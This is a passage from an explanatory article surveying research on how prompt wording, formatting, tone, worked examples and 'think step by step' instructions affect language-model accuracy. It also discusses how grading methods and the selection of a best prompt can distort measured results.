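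However, Genewein and colleagues cite *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) for the view that language models are also universal in principle. If so, a model could compute anything in roughly the sense that a patient clerk with pencil and paper can, but somebody would still have to write the program, and every step would have to go right.

Length matters as well. Genewein and colleagues show that an ideal predictor over all computable sources would accept a prompt for any target, but the prompt might have to be extremely long, and whether a short one would do is an open problem. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits for text prompts on transformers with standard attention:

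- For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers, whatever the prompt, unless the prompt's length grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the answers.
- When an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades over the later parts.
- When a prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the question gets lost, and different questions of the same length tend to get the same answer.
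- Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

The first of these seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' result, but their transformer uses a different kind of attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. This probably keeps a long prompt from diluting the question. Their transformer can also write out intermediate steps before its answer. The limits on short and long prompts describe what happens as lengths grow without bound, so they don't give a word count at which a real prompt becomes too short or too long. The hardness result means that a perfect prompt may exist but be too hard to find.

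### Where real models depart from the ideal

In small experiments, trained networks come close to the weighted average. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared a transformer with the exact formula on artificial tasks and found a close match. Uncertainty about the type of task disappeared after a few examples. Language models follow the formula less closely, and researchers have used coin flips to measure the difference.

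*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often start with a skewed estimate of how a coin will land. They then update on the flips in the prompt roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and most of the remaining error comes from the skewed start. Flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Under Bayes' rule, the statement and the flips are both evidence, and the statement won't necessarily count for more, however clear it is to a human reader.

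*BayesBench* (2026) gave models up to 100 flips, one per turn, from coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction. But smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones frequently became much too confident, with forecasts near 0 or 1 when the ideal forecast was far from both.

A subtler test checks whether forecasts agree with each other. In the two-coin example, the forecast after HHH is 0.67. It becomes 0.69 if the next flip is heads and 0.64 if it is tails, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.67 again. An ideal predictor always passes this test, since it can't expect its forecast to move in a particular direction. *AutoElicit* (2024) reviews research that found that language models fail the test, and argued that their learning from prompts isn't Bayesian at all. That conclusion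 seems too strong if the formula is only an approximation, but the failure does rule out the exact version. An ideal coin predictor also ignores the order of the flips, so its forecast is the same after HHT as after THH. In the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, however, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%.

Genewein and colleagues give some reasons for such gaps, including limited data, imperfect training and prompts unlike anything in the training text. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction, so there is less reason to expect a model to remain a faithful average over its pretraining data.

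Learned prefixes depart from the task-selection account in a different way. A soft prompt of six vectors brought the coin-trained transformer to ideal performance on the 20% coin, which none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts could do. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had never seen a coin flip, and it came close to ideal forecasts for sequences up to the length used in tuning. Those prompts can't have selected a learned task, because the network hadn't learned any. Soft prompts can instead push a network's internal activations into states that no text can produce. Even so, they never brought the pretrained networks to ideal performance on the two-coin mixture, a limit the theory predicts.

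Users can't type these vectors into a chat window, but the vectors show that a model can perform better than it does with the best text prompt, without any change to its weights. So someone who has tried every phrasing she can think of has learned more about text prompts than about the model.

### Missing knowledge, missing skill and missing wishes

When rewording doesn't help, the cause may be any of three things, and each has a different remedy.

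The model may lack knowledge, as when the office manager forgot to attach Exhibit B. It can then identify the task correctly and still get the answer wrong. This is often the easiest limit to remove, because the user can attach the missing document.

The model may lack a skill, as with the 90% coin or the counting task. More information about what the user wants won't help here, because identifying the task isn't the problem. Training can help, and so can splitting the task into parts the model already knows how to do, as when a prefix combined sorting with adding one. It is hard to tell a missing skill from one the prompt failed to trigger, because both lead to wrong answers. Petrov and colleagues suggest training a prefix for the task. If even that fails, the model probably lacks something it needs. This is a much stronger test than trying a few more phrasings, but it requires access to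 the model's internals and isn't conclusive, since prefixes sometimes do badly for other reasons.

A prompt may also leave out part of what the user wants. Petrov and colleagues give the example of "I didn't enjoy the movie". A model could continue the review, label it as negative or translate it into French, and each would be a competent response for some user. The four-task model was in this position before it got a prefix, and it scored about 25% even though it had the skills for all four tasks.

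Greater ability helps only partly with this limit. Suppose two people send a model the same contract and the same request to summarise it, but one wants three sentences and the other wants a table of every clause. The context is identical, so the model's probabilities are too. If it writes three sentences with probability q, it can write the table with probability at most 1 − q, so on average its first reply satisfies at most one of the two people. A better model may better predict what most people mean by "summarise". It can also ask, and the user's reply then supplies what the prompt left out.

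## How much do results move when only the wording changes?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when only the wording of the prompt changes. A much-quoted figure for it, 76 points, comes from an experiment that changed only the prompt's formatting, not its wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitals in labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after each label, the spacing between the parts, and the numbering style of the options.

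They tested several models of the time, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they kept the instruction and the solved examples fixed, drew ten formats at random, and recorded the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points. The 76-point spread, an extreme case, came from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On GPT-3.5 they tried 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

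The researchers also found that a format that suited one model didn't reliably suit another, so they had no single good format that everyone could learn. Changing the format could even reverse which model scored higher. When they compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, if one led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points with a different format.

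### Wrong answers and wrong marks

A score depends on the marking as well as the answers. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often use software that compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the most probable one as its answer. For open questions, the software may search the reply for a set pattern. Both methods take little effort, but either can mark a model wrong when a new prompt wording has changed only how the model expresses the correct answer.

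Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much prompt sensitivity comes from this. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. They marked the answers both with the usual software and with a judge, a second language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right.

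On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the software's scores for Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent, raising its average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the order never changed. On a mathematics benchmark where the software could already recognise that two expressions are equal, it did about as well as the judge. The variation therefore comes from crude marking, which better software can sometimes fix.

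Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing probabilities, so their spreads probably overstate how much formatting affected the models' ability to do the tasks. The size of the overstatement is hard to judge because Hua and colleagues also used newer models. The form of an answer also sometimes matters. If the office manager's list of contract deadlines goes straight into calendar software that accepts only one date format, she can't use a correct date in another format.

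A judge also has a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines this. Hua and colleagues checked their judge by replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, which barely changed the results, and by asking people to mark 600 answers per benchmark. The people largely agreed with the judge.

On 73% of questions, the people also gave the answers to all 12 templates the same mark, which Hua and colleagues count as evidence of stability. But on the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this happened on nearly half of them.

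### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. If a new wording corrects ten answers out of a hundred and makes ten others wrong, accuracy is the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual and mathematical questions, discarded rephrasings that seemed to change the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. Human checkers agreed that 92–98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing as the original. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all the wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 94.0% to 89.7%.

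All 13 models scored 3 to 6 points lower on the rephrased GSM8K problems, which doesn't look like chance. Some of the rephrasings may have been faulty, or the original problems may have been in the models' training data. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these figures may not hold for the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

Rewording changed results on individual questions much more than it changed average scores. Faghih and colleagues graded each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then took the model's most common grade across the wordings of each question. By this measure, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but on 21.8% of the questions, the most common grade differed from the grade for the original wording. Across all the models and benchmarks, models gave conflicting answers to different wordings of up to 47% of questions.

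In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, about 20 rephrasings of each question. On average, the share of questions a model got right in at least one version was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it got right in every version. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording, but it got 99.2% of the questions right in at least one version and only 38.2% right in every version.

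Getting every version right is a very demanding standard, though. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 equally hard versions correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The gap also grows with the number of versions, so it is a poor guide to how much one change of wording will affect average accuracy. Thakur and colleagues add that strong models lose more from rephrasing than they gain, but this is largely because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points.

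Some of their rephrasings also went beyond what most people would call wording, such as retelling a problem from the point of view of an artist or a detective, or breaking it into a chain of questions. Language models wrote the rephrasings, checked that they kept the original meaning and marked the answers. The researchers did not compare these checks with human judgement. On average, a model answered the original correctly but got at least one rephrasing wrong for 46% of questions. The figure was as low as 34% when different models did the writing, checking and marking.

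Smaller tests on other kinds of work found modest average effects. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording a forecasting system's rules for using its tools changed its accuracy by +0.2, −2.0 and +1.7 points on climate, energy and traffic data. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) concerns choices such as whether to attend first to a watercolour left out in the rain or to a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Rephrasing 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in what four models chose.

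### The same prompt a hundred times

An answer can also change when the wording doesn't. Separating the two causes requires running each prompt many times. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, at temperature 0. In theory, the software always picks the most probable token at that setting, so the 100 answers should be identical.

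With the standard prompt, GPT-4o was right in most runs on about 47% of the questions, but right in all 100 runs on only about 30%. Meincke and colleagues point out that 30% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. This comparison seems too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. But the answers did vary between runs, and this affects other experiments. Thakur and colleagues ran each version only once, reasoning that temperature 0 removes random variation, so some of the flips they attribute to wording might have happened even if the wording had stayed the same.

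The Wharton researchers also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order" on another. With 198 questions and 100 runs of each prompt, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points on at least one question. These two effects are therefore almost certainly real, but the 22-point gaps further down the researchers' list are less convincing.

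Over the whole benchmark, the differences mostly cancelled out. The researchers compared the two prompts on both models at three standards of success, and only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. In that one, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" when being right in most runs was enough. These results give people little reason to start or stop saying "please". The wording can matter a lot for a particular question, but nobody knows in advance which wording will help, so someone with an important question has a reason to ask it in several ways and compare the answers. Faghih and colleagues got some improvement by having models rephrase questions for themselves.

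A line telling the model how to lay out its answer had a clearer effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. But the share that each model got right in most runs barely changed. The line apparently made the models more consistent without making them better at science.

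### Politeness, insults and threats

Studies of tone seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things. In an early experiment, GPT-4o scored 80.8% on 50 questions with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of two questions.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), Cai, Shen and colleagues describe that experiment and report repeating the comparison in December 2025 with 1,446 questions from six subjects. They asked each question in three versions: a neutral one with nothing added, a polite one that began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a rude one that began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran every version ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The largest difference in accuracy was 3.2 points, in philosophy, where Llama did better with the neutral prompt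 than with the rude one.

Only 4 of the 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. However, the rude prompt did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included it and better in only 5. Rudeness may well make results slightly worse, but the difference would be hard to notice in ordinary use.

In *No Universal Courtesy* (April 2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues found a larger effect on a different measure. They collected 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored them on coherence, clarity, depth, responsiveness, memory of the conversation, toxicity, conciseness and readability. Polite prompts improved the average score by up to 11%. But none of the eight factors is correctness, so a model that matches the user's tone could score better on toxicity or readability without being right more often. Courteous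 or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

In July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, looked at accuracy and length together. They put 570 questions to four models in seven tones, from flattery to threats, and ran each combination ten times. These are some of the averages, with length in tokens:

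| Tone | GPT-4o: accuracy (%) | GPT-4o: length | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: accuracy (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 87.8 | 270 | 88.3 | 1,222 |
| Polite | 88.7 | 277 | 87.7 | 2,195 |
| Rude | 89.0 | 223 | 85.3 | 1,652 |
| Threatening | 88.7 | 261 | 87.0 | 1,605 |

Across the seven tones, accuracy varied by 0.8 to 3.0 points, depending on the model. Reply length varied far more. The shortest average reply was 13% to 44% shorter than the longest, which matters to anyone who pays by the token.

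The accuracy differences between tones are small even compared with the variation between runs of the same prompt. GPT-4o's ten runs with the neutral prompt ranged from 86.8% to 89.1%, a spread of 2.3 points, while its average accuracy differed by 1.2 points between the best and worst tones. Averaging over ten runs makes small differences easier to detect, but someone who ran each tone once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

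These prompts also differed in their instructions. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, while the neutral one asked for a single letter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Kumar and Dobariya found 25 cases where the rude prompt led to a wrong answer and the neutral one didn't. In about 20 of them, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. These errors could equally have come from the insult or from the instruction to answer immediately.

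The threat was that the model's environment would be "wiped and permanently terminated" if it chose the wrong option. Compared with the neutral prompt, the threat raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.5 points on the two OpenAI models and lowered it by 1.6 and 1.2 points on the two Gemini models. Since the direction of the effect depends on the developer, threatening a model is a poor general technique.

Many people also begin a prompt by telling the model it is an expert, a habit that goes back to GPT-3. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the later evidence as mixed. Some experiments found that roles improved reasoning or adaptation to a specialist field, while another found that personas in the system prompt did not reliably improve answers to factual questions.

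The effect of a persona may also depend on what is measured. Search Engine Journal covered an experiment in which personas improved tone and safety but reduced factual accuracy. The models with the most training in following instructions showed the largest gains and losses. On that evidence, a persona might help with a letter to the supplier but not with checking what the contract says.

### The luckiest of twenty prompts

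Some users offer models tips. In one well-known demonstration, a chatbot gave an unsatisfying answer without the offer of a tip in its system prompt and behaved properly with one. A single pair of answers isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the tip from chance. Testing many prompts and keeping the best one can also mislead, because it favours prompts that did well by chance.

Suppose the office manager's firm writes 20 prompts for checking contracts, tests each on 100 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the prompts are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its deviation due to chance, is

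√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt should therefore score about 59%, which looks 9 points better than average, and then go back to 50% on new questions.

This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, all 20 prompts are usually tested on the same 100 questions, which reduces the effect. Suppose 40 of the questions are so easy that every prompt gets them right, 40 are so hard that every prompt gets them wrong, and each prompt has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Only those 20 can separate the prompts, so the standard deviation falls to √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 questions. The winner then leads the average by about 4 points, which is still more than any effect of tone that Cai and colleagues found.

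Chance also affects the gap between the best and worst formats. If ten equally good formats were each tested on 1,000 questions, with 50% accuracy and independent errors, the expected gap would be nearly 5 points. Chance may therefore explain part of the median spread of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found, though probably less than 5 points of it, because their formats shared questions. A spread of 76 points is far too large to be due to chance.

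If the prompts do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. When the questions used for selection are new, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the best candidate should score (1.87 for 20 candidates), and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between prompts. When all the prompts are equally good, h² is zero and the formula gives the same 9 points as before. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and chance adds independent error with the same standard deviation, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 points and h² is one half. The winner then appears to lead the average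 by about 13 points, and about half of that lead is real.

Someone who edits a single prompt and keeps every change that raises the score has a similar problem. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points. The edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 2.6 points in those cases. After many rounds, a long prompt may contain several harmful instructions that each passed a test.

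*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends choosing the prompt on one set of labelled examples and measuring its performance on another. People may still choose a prompt that scored well on the first set partly by chance, but that chance won't inflate its score on the second.

A fair comparison of two prompts also needs a lot of questions. At 50% accuracy, reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 percentage point takes 5,000 questions per prompt if each prompt gets its own set. If both prompts share one set, and the outcome is a coin toss on a fifth of the questions and always the same on the rest, 1,000 questions are enough. Running a 50-question test a hundred times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make up for testing only 50 questions.

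Graders should accept a correct answer in any form unless the user needs a particular format. The baseline should be a prompt people would actually use. A test of a general technique, such as politeness, should also include several phrasings. "You poor creature" and "Do not waste my time" are both rude, but they may affect the answer for different reasons.

Few people would go to this much trouble over one contract, but the office manager can at least send the same request a few more times before rewording it.

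## Do worked examples and "think step by step" still help?

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K by 30 points. In recent tests of two much stronger models, the same kind of sentence raised mathematics scores by between 2 and 3 points. Writing out the reasoning may no longer help such models, or they may now do it without being told. To find out which, an experimenter has to stop a model from reasoning and measure how much accuracy it loses.

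### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the accuracy with written reasoning minus the accuracy with a direct answer. Most researchers get the direct answer by asking the model for one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) call this the requested baseline in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. If the model does reason there, the comparison can understate the gain, just as a drug trial would understate a drug's effect if many patients on the placebo bought the drug themselves.

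In their alternative, the forced baseline, the experimenter writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply, and the model has to continue from there. The software stops the model after 16 tokens, which is enough for a number but not for intermediate steps.

Ariel and colleagues compared the two baselines on 29 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with up to 35 billion parameters. They switched off any built-in reasoning mode and averaged each result over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) and HotpotQA (combining facts from several Wikipedia passages).

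The requested baseline told the models to give only the final answer, without any working. Many of them ignored this. The researchers counted an answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens, and used w for a model's share of long answers. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. These are the averages, with the median gain from chain-of-thought prompting in points:

| Benchmark | Average w (%) | Gain over requested baseline | Gain over forced baseline |
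|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43 | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| MATH-500 | 43 | 31.0 | 43.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32 | 20.5 | 23.7 |
| HotpotQA | 37 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, so a judge model checked a sample of 2,525 answers for steps towards the solution. On GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, it found a step in at most 1% of the short answers. It found one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the remaining long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. This makes w an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

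Written reasoning still helps greatly on mathematics. The panel includes some old and small models, but the gains are also large for a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model with 552 billion parameters. With written reasoning, it scored 28 points higher than with forced answers on GSM8K and 40 points higher on MATH-500.

The wording of the request also affected how often the models reasoned (w). When the request didn't mention working, w rose to 100% on GSM8K, so someone who pastes in a problem will get a long reply from these models whether or not she adds "think step by step". When the request forbade working "under any circumstances", w was still 33%. Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests tested.

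*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also often wrote out reasoning when their built-in reasoning was off or at its minimum. A visible inference appeared in 99.7% of answers to open-ended mathematics questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions. A strict instruction to answer without any reasoning lowered the open-ended figure to 62%, and accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed at around 85%, so those answers evidently didn't depend on written reasoning.

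Starting the reply for the model had a larger effect. Across four of the models, accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open-ended ones. Some of this loss may come from the method itself, since models sometimes left the answer box empty or didn't close it. But a loss of 51 points is hard to explain if these models no longer need to reason in writing.

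### Correcting for reasoning nobody asked for

The difference between the baselines was especially striking for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship. With its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought prompting improved its score on MATH-500 by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. The 2.7-point gain probably understates how much the model benefits from written reasoning, because it gave a long answer to 79% of the questions even when asked for the answer alone. The judge read 80 of its long answers to mathematics questions, and all 80 contained reasoning.

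A simple calculation connects the two gains. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and F the accuracy of forced answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested baseline is then a mixture of the two:

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

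C − requested accuracy = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0, so the predicted gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7. Unrequested reasoning therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 2.7 and 16.0.

The formula's assumptions are only roughly true. Across the panel, long requested answers on MATH-500 were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting and 17.7% with forced answers, so the long answers got most, but not all, of the benefit of reasoning. Short requested answers scored 24.3%, compared with 27.9% for forced ones.

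The choice of baseline matters most to people who compare models. Ariel and colleagues checked, for every pair of models, which one gained more from chain-of-thought prompting. On MATH-500, switching the baseline reversed the answer for 84 of 406 pairs. When they multiplied each forced gain by 1 − w, the answer differed from the one given by the requested baseline for only 24 pairs. On GSM8K, the same correction reduced the number of differing pairs from 83 to 48.

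On HotpotQA the correction didn't help, and the number of reversed pairs rose from 84 to 88. One reason is that the answers are often long names, so an answer can exceed 16 tokens without containing any reasoning. The judge found reasoning in only 20% of the long answers. A higher limit of 64 tokens would have excluded the long names, but it would also have missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning, because most of that reasoning was brief.

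The other reason is that the median gain on HotpotQA was only 0.7 points over the forced baseline, and multiplying a number that small by 1 − w leaves it near zero. Small differences unrelated to reasoning can then decide which model comes out ahead. The formula is useful where reasoning helps a lot and direct answers are short, as in mathematics, but you can't tell from w alone whether a new task meets those conditions.

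### Which models gain from the instruction?

The Wharton group that compared "Please" with "I order you" tested chain-of-thought prompting in its *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), with 25 trials of each question. It concluded that the technique helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and makes a negligible difference to reasoning models. Ariel and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on the baseline prompts used for comparison. Some asked for the answer alone, and others gave the question with no instruction about how to reply.

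Ariel and colleagues' own results suggest how much the choice of baseline matters. On MATH-500, each extra point of baseline accuracy went with 1.07 extra points of gain when the baseline used forced answers, but only 0.03 when it used requested ones. On GSM8K, stronger models seemed to gain more over the forced baseline and less over the requested one. Neither GSM8K trend was clearly different from zero, but they clearly differed from each other.

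The requested baseline is still the more useful one for someone deciding whether to type "think step by step", because it resembles what she would otherwise send. The Wharton conclusion is therefore reasonable advice about prompts, but it does not show that stronger models benefit less from reasoning, since they may already have been doing more of it.

A more dramatic claim comes from Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, who calls it the "Prompting Inversion". Khan gave GSM8K problems to three OpenAI models in three ways: the question alone, the question with a step-by-step instruction, and a longer prompt with strict rules. The rules told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and to avoid outside common sense. These are the scores, in per cent:

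| Prompt | GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86 | 88 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 96.36 |
| Strict rules | 93 | 97 | 94.00 |

The rules gave the best result on GPT-4o but did no better than the bare question on GPT-5. Khan argues that the rules stopped the older model from adding unwarranted assumptions but made the newer one interpret ordinary English too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. GPT-5 normally answered two years, but under the rules it added two years to Suzy's one and answered three.

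The evidence for this inversion is thin. It comes from one benchmark and one developer's models, with a single run of each problem. On GPT-4o, the prompt with rules solved four more problems out of 100. If two equally good prompts give different results on four problems, one of them will be right on all four one time in eight. Khan's error analysis is also shaky, because it presents a correct GPT-4o answer, 540 metres for a week of sprints, as a mistake.

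The GPT-5 result is more solid, with 79 errors under the rules and 48 with the step-by-step instruction. But it doesn't support the paper's title very well, because a one-line instruction still beat the bare question by 2.36 points. Part of that gain may come from how the answers were graded. The step-by-step prompt, unlike the bare question, asked the model to state its final answer clearly. When the software found no marked answer, it took the last number in the reply, a method Khan had already found unreliable.

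### From the prompt into training

Medicine provides an earlier example of a newer model making an elaborate prompt unnecessary. In 2023, Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt, which combined three techniques for answering medical exam questions. It searched a database for similar solved questions and added them to the prompt. These examples included step-by-step explanations written by GPT-4, which worked better than explanations written by human experts. Finally, it ran each question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took a majority vote.

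With five ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With Medprompt, a more elaborate prompting method, it scored 90.2%. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama et al., 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, scored 96.0% when given only the question. This comparison alone can't show that training had replaced the prompting method, because o1-preview may have been better in other ways too.

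Nori and colleagues tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Adding five examples lowered its score on MedQA, while a more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Majority voting still helped on every benchmark, but it works by running the model more times, so the gain comes from extra computation.

Open models allow a more direct comparison, because some of them have a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. Ariel and colleagues tested eight of these. Four of them scored as follows on MATH-500, in per cent:

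| Model | Forced answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 | 83.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.5 | 87.8 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.1 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.9 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

For these models, built-in reasoning did everything that the step-by-step prompt did and usually more. But training has made reasoning longer as well as automatic, and the built-in mode used far more text. The researchers allowed it up to 30,720 tokens, compared with 3,072 for the prompt. Even so, three of the eight models often reached the limit in reasoning mode and scored lower than they did with the prompt. When the researchers limited all eight models to 3,072 tokens, their average score in reasoning mode fell to 51.7%, compared with 90.2% with the prompt.

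OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models, so those models will reason whether or not the prompt says "think step by step". Models with reasoning switched off may respond to the instruction unpredictably. When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a step-by-step instruction with its reasoning mode off, it still mostly gave bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

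Repeating the prompt seems to have followed the same pattern. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent models the entire prompt twice in a row. This can help because a language model processes text from left to right, so at each token it can use only the tokens before it. If a contract comes before the question, the model processes the whole contract without the question. In the second copy, it can process each clause with the question already in its context.

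The Google researchers tested seven models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models didn't reason step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. At the lenient threshold the researchers used, chance would produce about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses, so the effect is real. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. On one, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 21% with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

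When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They had expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which gives them a second copy anyway. Repetition could still be worth trying on a model that answers directly, since it makes the input longer but not the reply. Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough, though. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question in reading-comprehension tasks and found no effect.

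### What examples still add

Worked examples can show the form of the answer, demonstrate a method, and convey the standard the user expects, but a model may need only some of this help.

Ariel and colleagues separated some of these effects by putting five solved questions, with answers but no working, before each new question. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy by 5.67 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 points in the forced one. The examples taught the models to give bare answers, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. This removed reasoning that the models would otherwise have done in the requested baseline, but there was none to remove in the forced one.

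On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of examples helped mostly with formatting, raising the share of answers in the right format from 56% to 99%. They improved the score by 21.7 points over the requested baseline when the software accepted answers only in a particular box, but by only 1.4 points when the researchers also accepted correct answers in other forms. Better formatting is valuable to someone whose software needs it, though a clear instruction would probably achieve much of this.

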